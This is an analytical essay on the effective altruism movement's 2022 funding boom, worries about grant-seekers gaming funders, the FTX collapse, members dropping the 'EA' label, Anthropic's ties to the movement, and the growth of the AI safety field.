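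MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, his popular book on longtermism, in August 2022. In *Announcing What We Owe The Future*, he had told members that he wanted the launch to promote longtermism widely and that making the New York Times bestseller list would be a huge win. The book made the list. In *Media*, MacAskill lists a TIME cover story, a New Yorker profile and half a dozen major podcasts that month. Asterisk's *What We Owe The Future* contrasts this publicity with the modest launch of his earlier book and recalls that advertisements were everywhere. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, attributed the coverage to a well-funded and organised movement that had decided to make longtermism famous.

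Five years earlier the Centre for Effective Altruism had shifted its effort away from the mass media because short articles left out too much of the reasoning. A book has room for more of it, and MacAskill could correct misunderstandings in a long interview. But many more people would see the advertisement than read the book, and they would hear about longtermism when its supporters had billions of dollars to give away.

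### The first warnings

Members had begun to worry in public months before the book came out. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) collects seven popular posts about money and its effects, all from March to May 2022. The earliest is Nathan Young's *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* (2022). Young had lived on about $12,000 a year after university and found it surreal that he could now apply for five times as much. He had seen little evidence that the Future Fund had lowered its standards for ordinary grants. But he thought a typical member could get $10,000 more easily than a year before, and he disliked a running joke that anyone with a whim, such as learning to rollerblade, should ask the fund to pay for it.

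A commenter on his post explained why members disagreed about salaries. Some valued the community mainly as a place where people troubled by the state of the world could help one another. They saw little sense in high pay, because committed people would donate the excess, while others would come for the salary and dilute the group. Other members saw the community as a professional project that needed to recruit the rest of the world, and thought work on the biggest problems should pay as well as a hedge fund. The commenter valued the first kind of community but leaned towards the second where the two conflicted.

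In early April a member using the name CitizenTen published "The Vultures Are Circling". CitizenTen reported that people were boasting online about easy grants ("all I had to do was pretend to care about x") and that others were setting up chat groups to share ways of gaming applications. CitizenTen also claimed to know 16-year-olds who had received more than the median American salary, and 21-year-olds with grants of six or seven figures.

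Despite the post's title, CitizenTen didn't want funders to retreat. CitizenTen thought that stricter funding would make funders as timid as everyone else, and that refusing young people would waste talent. Testing people for loyalty to the movement's usual opinions would drive out independent thinkers, which is evaporative cooling again. The post therefore offered little remedy. When a reader asked how common the behaviour was and what the evidence was, CitizenTen answered that it was "not yet very common at all" and that the evidence was hearsay, anecdotes and conversations.

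CitizenTen's description of the Atlas scholarship as having no strings attached was misleading. Under the programme's rules, students were supposed to treat it as professional development funding, for things like tuition, travel and textbooks, and the organisers held the money in a trust until the student turned 18. The conditions were still fairly loose, because the student could then choose to receive it all at once.

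### When belonging began to pay

George Rosenfeld made the argument about motives more carefully on 12 April. He wrote that a few years earlier, effective altruists were expected to give away much of their money, and they lost some social standing because most people found the ideas off-putting. Those who joined anyway had usually thought hard and become convinced. By 2022 a student could join and get free dinners, free travel and a paid role. The earlier sacrifices had helped filter out unconvinced people without anyone having to screen them, and the new money weakened that filter.

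Rosenfeld worried more about honest students who would stop asking questions than about liars. He imagined a first-year student who reads a free book and learns that organisations will pay people to run a longtermist group and fly them around the world. This student has little reason to look for flaws in longtermism and a lot to lose by finding one. Several organisers had told Rosenfeld that they weren't convinced of longtermism but were going where the money was. He had also heard people talk, possibly jokingly, about pretending to be effective altruists to get a free trip.

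The danger is greater for longtermism than for malaria work, because a trial can show a bednet charity that its programme has failed, while longtermists have to rely on their willingness to doubt their own work. Longtermism was also the best-funded part of the movement, so its members had the most money to lose by doubting it.

Rosenfeld still thought that most of the spending was probably worthwhile, and some replies gave reasons to agree. One reader said the movement's frugality had put them off in earlier years. They thought that if members believed student groups did so much good, they should have been willing to pay for them, and that their reluctance made them look more interested in seeming altruistic than in doing good. Another reader, who hired people, said candidates asked why an important job didn't pay above the market rate more often than they asked why it paid so much.

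Frugality had also kept out people the movement could have used, as any demanding test of commitment does. Another commenter mentioned those who wanted an ordinary middle-class life and went to work for technology companies instead. That commenter wanted new signals of commitment that would be hard to fake. Others proposed checking for kindness when hiring, and adopting a start-up programme's early rule against funding unpleasant founders, however promising.

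Two people who knew community builders disagreed about whether community building had become an attractive job. One was a little sad that the work was now comfortable and brought status, and trusted the typical new organiser less than the typical earlier one. Manuel Allgaier, who ran the movement's German organisation, replied that the work was still hard, paid less than he and his peers could earn elsewhere, and had much less status than research. Both could be right, since a wage that seems modest to a German professional may seem very good to a student.

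### Judicious ambition

MacAskill's essay in May was the most prominent reply. He recommended "judicious ambition", meaning taking large opportunities while guarding against waste and damage to the movement's culture. He accepted Rosenfeld's point about filters. Living on rice and beans is easier for someone who really cares than for someone who is faking, so he took the moral claims of people who lived that way seriously. He couldn't tell much about the sincerity of someone who flew business class. He also worried that people would come to believe whatever helped them get grants.

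But he thought the movement was more likely to fail by doing too little. People criticise organisations that waste money, but they rarely blame anyone for failing to found a good one. He calculated that if a place at a retreat for newcomers costs $200, and one guest in 500,000 goes on to earn and donate $100 million as a result, the donations cover the cost. He thought the true odds were far better, given Bankman-Fried and a few others.

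This calculation can justify almost any expense. At odds of one in 10,000, it would allow $10,000 for each guest. MacAskill didn't recommend spending that much, and warned that extravagance could defeat its own purpose. But the calculation doesn't account for guests whom a free weekend attracts for the wrong reasons, and its estimate of the benefits relied heavily on a single fortune whose value he knew to be volatile.

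MacAskill's advice on grants had a similar weakness. He described a funder who makes 100 grants of $100,000. Of these, 99 achieve nothing, and one uncovers a way to spend $100 million that does 20% more good per dollar than the funder's other options. The funder has spent $10 million for a gain worth $20 million. This is a good argument for experiments, but it also means a funder can learn little about grantees from their failure, because a sincere grantee and a pretender would each most likely be among the 99. MacAskill expected funders not to renew grants to weak projects, which would limit how long a pretender could last but not how many could try.

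He thought most of the spending that upset people resulted from carelessness, and that some stories had become distorted as they spread. He suggested taking spending seriously, avoiding luxury on campuses, and praising organisations that closed when their work failed. One was No Lean Season, an anti-poverty programme whose managers closed it after a trial found less benefit than they had hoped and they had to stop working with a partner organisation. He also pointed out that the Future Fund had rejected over 95% of applications in its open call. He was a member of the fund's team, so he knew its work well but was also defending his own decisions.

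Oliver Habryka replied that the essay left out the largest risk. He feared that the money would give members reasons to deceive one another and attract newcomers who were more willing to do so.

### Kuhn's argument about grift

Ben Kuhn developed the same objection later that month. He thought Rosenfeld and MacAskill had written mainly about money looking bad to outsiders or clouding the judgement of well-meaning people. Kuhn was more concerned about people who didn't share the movement's values at all and saw it as a source of easy money.

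Kuhn argued that, unless somebody intervened, grifters would eventually take nearly everything. If they took only half the money, the movement would do half as much good, which is bearable in a field where the best projects may do a hundred times as much good as ordinary ones. But he expected the losses to grow. Grifters want to keep their income, so they have reason to hide who is doing real work and to gain influence over the people who might expose them. They also prefer to work with one another, and honest members find the atmosphere unpleasant and leave.

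The loss from grifters can exceed the money they take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder spends $100 million and 10% goes to grifters, who produce nothing. The direct loss is $10 million. If the grifters also make the funder's information less reliable, so that the other $90 million does 30% less good, that is equivalent to losing another $27 million, for a total of $37 million. A funder would find this indirect loss much harder to measure.

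Kuhn took his model from large companies, and especially from *Moral Mazes*, a study of corporate managers. Managers who care most about promotion tend to get promoted ahead of those who care about the company. These ambitious managers distrust colleagues who act on principle, because such people are harder to predict. They also control what their superiors hear. At a company where a friend of Kuhn's had worked, senior people from other departments signed a memo to stop an incompetent manager's promotion. The memo worked once, but the manager got the promotion at the next opportunity.

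Unlike a company's middle managers, most grantees can't filter what the people above them hear from everybody else, because they only have a one-off grant. Regrantors and the heads of grant-receiving organisations were closer to Kuhn's managers, as they chose other people and reported on how they were doing. Kuhn's argument is therefore strongest for a movement with several layers between the donor and the work, and the FTX money was adding such layers.

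One critic accepted the concern but couldn't see how grifters would rise. The critic argued that a newcomer might win a first grant by saying the right things but would have to show results to get more, and that a grifter who produced good results might no longer count as one. Another reader asked for examples of AI safety organisations that had lost funding because they achieved too little. People replied with two names and mentioned others that weren't public. The need to show results is a weak safeguard if funders rarely base renewals on them, and results in AI safety are hard to judge in any case.

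A third commenter thought the word "grifter" separated impostors from sincere members too sharply. If the most charming of any ten sincere members ends up with the most influence, the movement rewards charm even though no impostor has joined. The commenter had heard a joke that a few weeks of socialising in Oxford might do more for European policy as a cause than spending the same time writing about it. That would be a problem for a movement of any size, but charming people can win more when grants are larger.

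### Who should feel welcome

On 21 May some community builders argued that the movement's culture was unusual, valuable and easy to lose. They feared that newcomers who valued money and comfort would gradually replace people who valued careful reasoning, and that few leaders were thinking about what the movement should be like in ten or twenty years. They also argued that even if grantmakers stayed rigorous, most newcomers would first meet an ordinary student organiser, and a promising person who heard bad arguments from one might not come back.

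They wanted funders to ask for more from applicants, and thought it could be healthy for people to pay their own way to a conference about helping the world. They said that shortly before the movement's London conference that spring, the organisers had sent round a link that gave automatic admission even to people who had already been rejected. They also gave an objection to each of their proposals. For example, extra requirements would also deter busy people and sincere newcomers, while a determined grifter would still meet them.

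A staff member at Giving What We Can wanted effective altruism to be a "big tent", a movement that welcomes people with varied causes, backgrounds and degrees of commitment. MacAskill's book was about to bring in many curious readers. One new member of Giving What We Can, who had begun helping with a local group, had left one of the movement's conferences "discouraged and embarrassed". They felt that they earned too little to count as a serious donor and didn't belong without a job in the movement.

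The writer proposed presenting effective altruism as a question about how to do the most good, not as a fixed set of answers. Organisations would offer people easy first steps and thank them for whatever good they did. The writer didn't think that "anything goes", and wanted members to keep making bold and unintuitive claims when they had good arguments for them, and to expect newcomers to correct some of their mistakes.

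Thomas Kwa, who had helped run two university groups, objected that this was easy to applaud but harder to do, because organisers have limited time and an hour spent with someone mildly interested can't be spent with someone who might change career. He also thought it dishonest to celebrate small good deeds out of proportion to their value. If somebody asks whether volunteering at an animal shelter is among the best things they can do, he thought members should explain why it probably isn't. The writer agreed with him about the shelter, and part of the dispute disappeared when Kwa realised he had read "big tent" as "big movement".

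Another reader gave the best argument for variety. Welcoming people with other interests wastes a little effort if the movement has chosen the right causes. But if it has chosen the wrong ones and driven away everyone who might have noticed, the mistake could last for decades. The argument assumes that people with other interests have good judgement, so a movement that welcomes them also needs high standards of reasoning.

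The two sides were mostly thinking of different newcomers. A schoolteacher who donates a tenth of their income takes nothing from the movement's funders, so welcoming that person creates no opportunity for grift. The risk comes from people who want grants, jobs or free travel. A movement can therefore welcome people freely while being strict about whom it funds, and few writers on either side would have objected to that. This was hard to do in 2022 because many campuses used the money to welcome students, whose first contact with effective altruism might be a free dinner.

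### What anyone knew about motives

The best-documented facts are the amounts, since funders published the size of the Future Fund's grants, the Atlas scholarships and the fellowships in the Bahamas. They also put the stories about teenagers in proportion. The fund's 119 grants under $50,000 made up 45% of its grants but totaled only about $2 million. If pretenders had received all of them, they would have taken less than 2% of the fund's money. The 41 largest grants, each of $500,000 or more, totaled $109 million. A serious loss to grift at the fund would have had to involve these larger grants, which hardly any of the warnings discussed.

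Evidence of insincerity was much weaker. In the firmest case, the organisers of a prominent university group confirmed that somebody had lied about their role in it to seek money from FTX. Kuhn had spoken to a person with substantial funding who acknowledged that their project did little for the donors' stated goals, though Kuhn thought it could still do a great deal of good. Rosenfeld had heard directly from the doubtful organisers he described. The boasts about pretending to care, the chat groups for gaming applications and a story about students at expensive London restaurants were all reported second-hand, without names.

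One commenter offered hearsay to the contrary, about a sceptic they knew who had gone to a conference looking for bad actors and hadn't found many. Critics of the movement also passed on figures that nobody could check. One critic put the promotional budget for *What We Owe the Future* at roughly $10 million, but a forum reader couldn't find the source of the number or how much of the money the publisher had spent.

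Nobody measured how many grantees were insincere. The Future Fund's low acceptance rate doesn't prove that few were, because a strict screen removes pretenders only if the reviewers can recognise them. If 200 of the 1,700 applicants had been faking and the reviewers couldn't tell, about 8 of the 69 successful applicants would have been faking too, the same 12% as among all applicants.

Atlas came closest to collecting data on its recipients, but it asked whether they needed the money. In *Atlas Fellowship*, a rejected applicant questioned why high school students needed $50,000 each, and estimated the full cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per student. A fellow replied with the results of an internal poll. Of the 50 to 60 who answered, 7 said their parents were already paying for everything, 9 had full scholarships elsewhere, and 36 said a full scholarship would help their careers or reduce their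 loans. Another reader noted that students who hoped for more money had a reason to answer that way. The organisers cut the scholarship to $10,000 in the programme's second year and were closing the programme by November 2023, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*.

The Future Fund might have learned more if it hadn't shut down in November, nine months after it opened. It had randomly assigned some people to different versions of its regranting programme and planned to review the results in the autumn. One reader suggested following up all applicants after a few years, including those the fund had rejected, to see whether its choices had made a difference. That would have been close to a real test of its screening.

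Almost all of this debate was about the people who might receive the money. In May 2022, however, a reader asked the Future Fund whether putting FTX in its name had been wise, since a scandal at the company could hurt effective altruism. The reader got no answer. That month, MacAskill's example of good signalling was Bankman-Fried, whom he praised for being a vegan and driving a Toyota Corolla. Living on rice and beans is a costly signal from someone who could have spent the money on something they wanted more, but a billionaire gives up almost nothing by driving a cheap car, and it can win the trust of people who control where talent and reputation go.

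## After the FTX collapse: who left and who dropped the name

Bankman-Fried kept his good reputation for about six more months. In early November 2022, news reports showed that Alameda Research, his trading firm, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't repay them because it had secretly passed billions of dollars of it to Alameda. The EA Forum's *FTX collapse* cites a press report that the exchange held less than $1 billion in liquid assets against $9 billion in liabilities. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

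The Future Fund's staff resigned the same week. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to grantees for the painful position they were in, and could offer only to answer questions in a personal capacity. One reader asked them about a claim that people in the movement had known of earlier misconduct by Bankman-Fried and protected his reputation.

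On 17 November 2023, a year after FTX collapsed, OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and much of the press attributed the removal to the movement. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

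Members were still arguing about the board's reasons in 2025, in the replies to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), a post whose title borrows the board's phrase. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda thought that Altman's conduct towards the board was reason enough to fire him. He added that the board had needed Adam D'Angelo's vote, and that as far as he knew D'Angelo was not an effective altruist. Another member replied that this conduct mostly concerned safety procedures, and that both sides had come to see the fight as a referendum on effective altruism by the time Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, went over to Altman. They could both be right, since Nanda was explaining why the directors acted and the other member was describing how everyone else understood it.

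If people joined effective altruism because it was well regarded, some of them should have left when it no longer was. The FTX collapse is only a rough test of this, because it also eliminated a large source of grants and gave idealists a reason to leave.

### What the surveys found

On the EA Survey's ten-point scale, average satisfaction with the community was 7.26 in 2020, 7.16 in 2022 and 7.11 in 2024. The decline is too small to distinguish from chance. The 2022 survey was open when FTX collapsed, so its average mixes answers from before and after.

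A smaller Rethink Priorities survey, with 398 respondents between December 2023 and early January 2024, had gloomier results. Average satisfaction was 6.77, down from 6.99 among people who had answered just after the collapse. Respondents remembered being even less satisfied at the end of 2022 than they were now, but those whose earlier answers Rethink Priorities could check had given higher scores at the time. They may have misremembered, but Rethink Priorities thought it more likely that they were recalling a low point some weeks later, when more details had come out.

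Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 22% cited the movement's choice of causes as a very important reason, 20% its leadership, 19% diversity and inclusion, and 18% scandals. FTX itself came up in 13% of these answers and the OpenAI affair, then only weeks old, in 4%. Members had complained about causes, diversity and elitism for years, so it is odd that they would have lowered satisfaction after 2022 in particular. Rethink Priorities suggested that the collapse had shaken members' faith in their leaders, to whom many had deferred, and made them more willing to listen to old criticisms.

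Long-standing members were the least satisfied. In 2024, respondents who had become involved before 2010 reported an average satisfaction of 6.25, compared with 7.55 for those who joined in 2024. This counts against the idea that status-seekers were the ones let down, because nobody joined for prestige before 2010. But FTX probably didn't cause the gap, as earlier members were already less satisfied before the collapse. The newest members also knew about the scandal when they joined, so it was unlikely to disappoint them.

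In the 2024 survey, about 86% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, and answers did not differ strikingly by the year people had joined. If the boom of 2021 and 2022 had brought in many people with little attachment to the aims, those who joined then should have been less likely to expect to stay, unless the less attached had already left.

### People who were no longer there to ask

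People who left in disgust in 2022 had little reason to fill in a questionnaire two years later, and their absence can make a community look happier than it is. In an invented example, 900 members rate their satisfaction at 7.3 on average and 100 rate it at 3, for an overall average of 6.87. If 80 of those 100 leave, the average rises to 7.21 without anyone becoming happier.

One reader thought the winter survey showed signs that the unhappiest people had stopped answering, because scores between 3 and 5 had become more common since late 2022 but almost nobody now gave a 1. Rethink Priorities replied that too few people had ever chosen the lowest scores for anyone to conclude much, and that some dissatisfied people might be more eager than others to answer, so that they could complain.

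Early members have had more years in which to leave, so the same bias should make those who remain an unusually contented group. They are still less satisfied than newcomers, and the gap would probably be wider if the survey could reach everyone who had ever joined.

The number of survey respondents who gave their gender fell from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024, but the drop is not a count of departures from the movement. Rethink Priorities tried to follow 2,096 people on the left and centre-left from 2022, and three quarters of them did not reappear in 2024. Some had left the movement, and others had changed their email address, missed the announcement or grown tired of surveys. Without knowing what share of people drop out between surveys in uneventful years, nobody can say how many left because of FTX. The 2024 total was still 18% higher than the 1,621 in 2020, before the boom.

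Records of what people did are more useful here because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to answer questions. Giving What We Can had fewer donors and received less money in 2023 than in 2022. Traffic to the movement's introductory web page fell to its lowest level since the figures began in 2017, and the newsletter lost a few subscribers after two years of growth. The reader who collected these numbers noted that AI had been constantly in the news in 2023, which ought to have brought in more people. Some people clearly stopped giving or never joined, but the figures don't show whether they had cared about status.

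### The end of the Lightcone offices

*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) is the fullest inside account of what had gone wrong, written by two people who had hosted the community during the boom. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, opened a free office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related projects. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, and the organisers guessed that 500 to 600 people had used the office. In January 2023 they told members that it would close in March. The account includes the messages in which Habryka and Pace had explained why.

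Ben Pace wrote that "many more careerist EAs" now worked at the office and came to events. He thought many newcomers lacked a deep passion for doing right and wanted an interesting, well-paid job among nice nerds, or had noticed how easily people were handing out money. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was curious about some research or trying to work out how the rewards were allocated, because the questions sounded the same. Another had come to the office looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano" (Christiano is a prominent alignment researcher). When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they hoped to find, they said they didn't know much about him and were repeating a colleague's phrase.

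Pace also acknowledged that Lightcone invited some people because its staff admired their work and others because they were in good standing with the wider movement, for example through major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Over the previous year he had come to choose people mainly for their standing, even though he increasingly doubted that such people cared about ethics or had done great work. A persuasive newcomer who won one large grant could therefore also get a desk in Berkeley without having to persuade anyone else.

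Oliver Habryka had broader doubts. He thought the office made sense only if the community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and he no longer trusted that it was. He had written much of his list of worries in October 2022, before FTX failed. He wrote that as money and status increased, people became more anxious about who belonged to the inner circle, and that he felt this anxiety too. He had given in to pressure to keep interesting but awkward people out of the office, which he now thought was probably a terrible mistake. Influential people had asked him to delete or discourage harmless LessWrong posts, apparently to protect reputations. He also thought many people who said they did alignment research were mainly trying to make the field look respectable.

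Both observers disliked what their community had become, and Habryka admitted it. He suspected that his gloom came partly from watching his surroundings become more professional, and he knew that people in that position often invent clever reasons for preferring the past. His October list is still useful evidence about the effects of popularity because he wrote it before the scandal, while the movement was popular, so it can't be dismissed as hindsight.

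Some readers questioned the reasoning. One couldn't see why quite a few of the points on Habryka's list made the office harmful, but thought others were among the best reasons to close it. Another asked what the community's part in founding OpenAI, more than seven years earlier, had to do with closing a building in 2023, and wanted examples from the last six months. The organisers didn't fully agree either. One wrote that the office had seemed worth running almost to the end, and that the main reason to stop was the chance to do something better. The same organiser expected that if the office had existed five years earlier and Bankman-Fried had asked for a place in it, Lightcone would have given him one.

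Habryka also criticised MacAskill in the discussion, saying that MacAskill had repeatedly sacrificed the community's health and some intellectual honesty for popularity and prestige. Someone who knew MacAskill replied that he found media work and meetings with important people stressful and did them out of duty. Habryka answered that people most often pursue prestige because it seems useful for their cause, and that this can do as much damage as vanity. He later withdrew some of the details after speaking to MacAskill. If Habryka is right about motives, screening out selfish applicants would leave much of the problem in place, because committed members can also pursue prestige for the movement's sake.

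Lightcone converted a run-down Berkeley hotel into Lighthaven, a venue that mostly hosts events and programmes. About 10 to 20 people work there permanently, compared with the 100 or more who had lasting access to the old office. When a reader asked in 2025 how this was different, Habryka said that Lightcone now charged for most things, which made people's behaviour around the organisers much less strange and sycophantic. A visitor who pays for a room has less need to impress the host. Charging also excludes people with little money, a drawback Habryka accepted when he said he would charge even if some worthwhile arrangements fell through.

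### Becoming "EA-adjacent"

At least among people who still answered surveys, far more stopped using the movement's name than stopped doing its work. In the winter of 2023–24, Rethink Priorities asked its 398 respondents what they had changed.

| Change | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas | 31% |
| Temporarily stopped promoting EA | 15% |
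| Stopped using the movement's online spaces | 6.8% |
| Permanently stopped promoting its ideas or projects | 6.3% |
| Stopped attending its events | 5.5% |
| Stopped working on any of its projects | 4.3% |
| Stopped donating | 2.5% |

Dropping the name was common even among satisfied members. The other changes in the table tended to go together, and most were rare except among people whose satisfaction was below the middle of the scale. People who had dropped the name were, if anything, less likely to have stopped attending, working or donating, so most of them seem to have made a decision about publicity.

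"EA-adjacent" became the usual label for people close to the movement who didn't call themselves members. A blogger named Matt argued on the EA Forum that people who would happily have called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 had adopted the label to escape a bad reputation. He thought this was selfish, and also silly because anyone who asks about a person's links to the movement usually knows the answer already. He gave several causes, including timid advice from communications staff and a generation's fear of guilt by association, but his main explanation was trauma. In his account, effective altruists had watched a student club grow into a movement with tens of billions of dollars and then lose more than half of that money in a few days, and they assumed everyone else was still thinking about the collapse.

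Matt called his essay speculation, and the replies suggest that he had treated several different groups as one. One reader began keeping a distance before FTX collapsed, after raising concerns about a prominent writer with the movement's leaders and getting a response that felt weak. Others may have felt similarly betrayed when they learned that leaders had trusted Bankman-Fried. The same reader compared the label to "Christian", which may mislead a listener who has met only Mormons. A person who wants to seem impartial about AI may avoid any label. Another reader recalled that in Britain, many people who worked on the movement's causes were already avoiding the name before 2020, because they thought of effective altruism as a question rather than an identity.

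In an unusually candid reply, one person said they sometimes claimed to be only adjacent to effective altruism, and gave four possible reasons: real differences with more devoted members, an unconscious concern for status, worry about future jobs, and a wish to be more persuasive. They suspected that the flattering reasons often hid the others. If people can't identify their own motives, a survey that asks about them won't reveal much.

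Whatever their reason, each respected person who drops the name worsens its reputation for those who keep it, which gives them more reason to drop it too. In a discussion titled *Netflix Series on FTX collapse*, one member described watching many friends stop calling themselves effective altruists, and thought they should have stayed and explained what the movement was for. Another member, who had moved on to campaigning for a pause in AI development, still acknowledged a connection to the movement when asked, and was angry with friends who had not defended their shared work.

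### Anthropic's account of its ties

The most public argument about the name concerned Anthropic, the AI company founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of its early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. In March 2025 Wired quoted Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as saying "I'm not the expert on effective altruism" and calling it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

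burner2 thought these answers were misleading and listed the connections. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the company that January. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were both early investors. The trust that could exercise significant control over Anthropic included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a former managing director of GiveWell. burner2 accepted that nobody at Anthropic had to identify with the movement, but thought they could simply have said that many of their colleagues were motivated by its principles. If the company was evasive about facts that anyone could look up, burner2 trusted it less to be honest when more was at stake.

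Lorenzo Buonanno gave the fullest defence. He said the pledges were more than ten years old, from a time when the movement was very different, and that plenty of people outside it give to charity and want to improve the world. He imagined a Catholic who starts a company with Catholic investors and some Catholic staff, and later leaves the Church. That founder, he argued, could truthfully say the company was not Catholic. Others noted that being married to an expert doesn't make someone an expert, and that Askell displayed her pledge on her own website, which she would be unlikely to do if she wanted to hide it.

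The analogy works better for how people identify themselves than for how much they know. A lapsed Catholic can say "I'm not Catholic", but it would be odd for them to suggest they hardly know what Catholics believe. One critic found the couple's 2017 wedding page, which said they were both excited about effective altruism. Another reader thought quoting it was unfair, while a third thought it was justified in this case because the public has an interest in what an AI executive thinks of the movement. There is also little evidence for the case against Anthropic. As one reader complained, the post's title implies a habit, but its evidence of evasion was a few sentences a journalist had selected from longer interviews. Daniela Amodei gave a much clearer answer in a later interview, comparing her position to sharing some of a political ideology without belonging to the party. Askell wrote in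 January 2026 that her own remark was true, that it came from a longer and better explanation, and that she had no control over how much of it Wired printed.

An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist, and knew many colleagues who felt the same, thought the quotations were misleading when read alone. But the employee sympathised with anyone whose interviewer might be looking for the most damaging line, and pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also came from effective altruists. An executive might therefore avoid the label because they disagreed with these critics about whether to build advanced AI at all, and not because of FTX.

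Ben West worried that donors would underestimate the value of the effective altruism community, and give it less, if successful organisations never mentioned how it had helped them. Companies like Anthropic had drawn staff and money from the community, which other people paid to maintain. West also saw that too much scrutiny made hiring harder. Several people he had wanted for leadership jobs had declined because they didn't want strangers on the EA Forum discussing their private lives.

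### Careerists who left, or members who hid

On Chapman's model, the people who came for prestige should have left after the collapse, whereas with evaporative cooling it would have been the moderates. The surveys give little support to evaporative cooling. Members agreed slightly less in 2024 than in 2022 that the very long-term future matters most, and many people on the political left had moved towards the centre.

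The available evidence suggests, though not strongly, that more of the careerists stayed and dropped the name than left the movement. In the winter survey, about seven times as many people had dropped the name as had stopped working on the movement's projects. The true ratio must be lower, because people who had left mostly didn't answer. For the two groups to be equal in a community of 1,000, about 237 people would have had to leave without being counted, since 31% of the remaining 763 is also about 237. A loss of nearly a quarter is possible, given how many people disappeared from the main survey, but the other figures can be explained without it.

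Even if few people left, that wouldn't show that the movement hadn't attracted careerists. Bankman-Fried's grants ended in November 2022, but Open Philanthropy was still funding AI safety, and companies such as Anthropic were hiring. A person who had come for a good salary and interesting colleagues could keep both and stop mentioning effective altruism. On a survey, that person would look the same as a committed researcher who had dropped the name to protect the work.

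## AI safety work grows beyond effective altruism

People who stopped calling themselves effective altruists could keep their careers in AI safety because the field now had many employers of its own. In September 2025 a contributor to the EA Forum listed 70 organisations doing technical AI safety work and 45 doing policy, governance or campaigning, with some on both lists. Together they had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, up from roughly 400 in 2022. Technical staff had doubled to about 600, and the rest had grown fivefold to about 500. Around 135 of the 1,100 worked at government bodies created after 2022 in Britain, the United States and the European Union.

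These numbers are rough. The contributor found organisations partly with an AI search tool and estimated their staff from their websites. A reader at a Berkeley research centre said the centre had about 18 technical safety staff rather than the 10 listed, and that many academics do this work without calling it AI safety. Another reader, whose institute was listed as having 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI. Overall, readers expected the true total to be higher.

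### Competition to get in

The number of people trying to enter the field has grown much faster than the field. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about three months, rose roughly twentyfold in the three years to late 2025. According to Transformer, the programme had become almost as hard to get into as Harvard. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Even if places had quadrupled while applications rose twentyfold, an applicant's chances would have fallen by four fifths.

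A review of hiring in the field from April 2026 reported that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish one that year, about twice the field's entire workforce in the 2025 count. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* describes months of mostly unsuccessful applications. Yet employers couldn't find enough operations staff or enough senior researchers to supervise beginners, and the review estimated that there were only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. The shortage of mentors that Critch complained about in 2018 had persisted through eight years of growing popularity.

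The rewards have grown too. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) estimated that a technical safety researcher could start on about $1 million a year at some companies, including shares, in an exciting and high-status job. If such rewards were attracting people with little interest in the cause, more trainees might leave the field after their training. MATS said in an advertisement on a mailing list for language researchers that 80% of those who finished its programme before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. Its newer figure, for everyone who finished before 2026, is 75% (MATS). The difference is small, the latest trainees have had less time to find jobs, and the figures don't measure motives.

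### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AI

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours, the movement's main careers organisation, announced that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the staff explain that they thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them had expected five years earlier. Few people were working on the risks, and governments had not yet settled laws on AI. The staff also said they had too few writers and researchers to cover AI well alongside everything else.

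80,000 Hours had ranked AI at the top of its list of problems since 2016, and its advisers already gave priority to people interested in it. The change was still large for everybody else. The organisation would do little or no research on careers outside AI, publish almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AI, and do less to build the effective altruism community. It kept its old articles online and went ahead with a general career guide, which already had a book deal. The staff admitted that other causes would get less attention as a result and that they were "taking a bet".

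Many members objected, including some who didn't doubt that AGI was close. One pointed out that 80,000 Hours had brought a great many people into effective altruism, whether or not its staff saw that as their purpose, and that the announcement hardly mentioned the loss of this role. Another asked why the organisation hadn't set up a separate brand for AI careers and kept its reputation as a broad adviser, and thought it could lose credibility for years if AI progress stalled. In *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a self-described young newcomer thought the decision might be justified but was wary of how little say the community had had in it.

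The loss of newcomers seems the most serious of these drawbacks. A student who looked up careers in global health used to find a website that compared causes, and might change their mind about which to work on. The same student now finds old articles on health and new ones on AI. The worry about credibility is weaker, because continuing to cover many causes was also risky. If AGI arrives by 2030, an advisory organization that spent half of the preceding five years on other careers will have wasted much of the time when its advice on AI could have helped.

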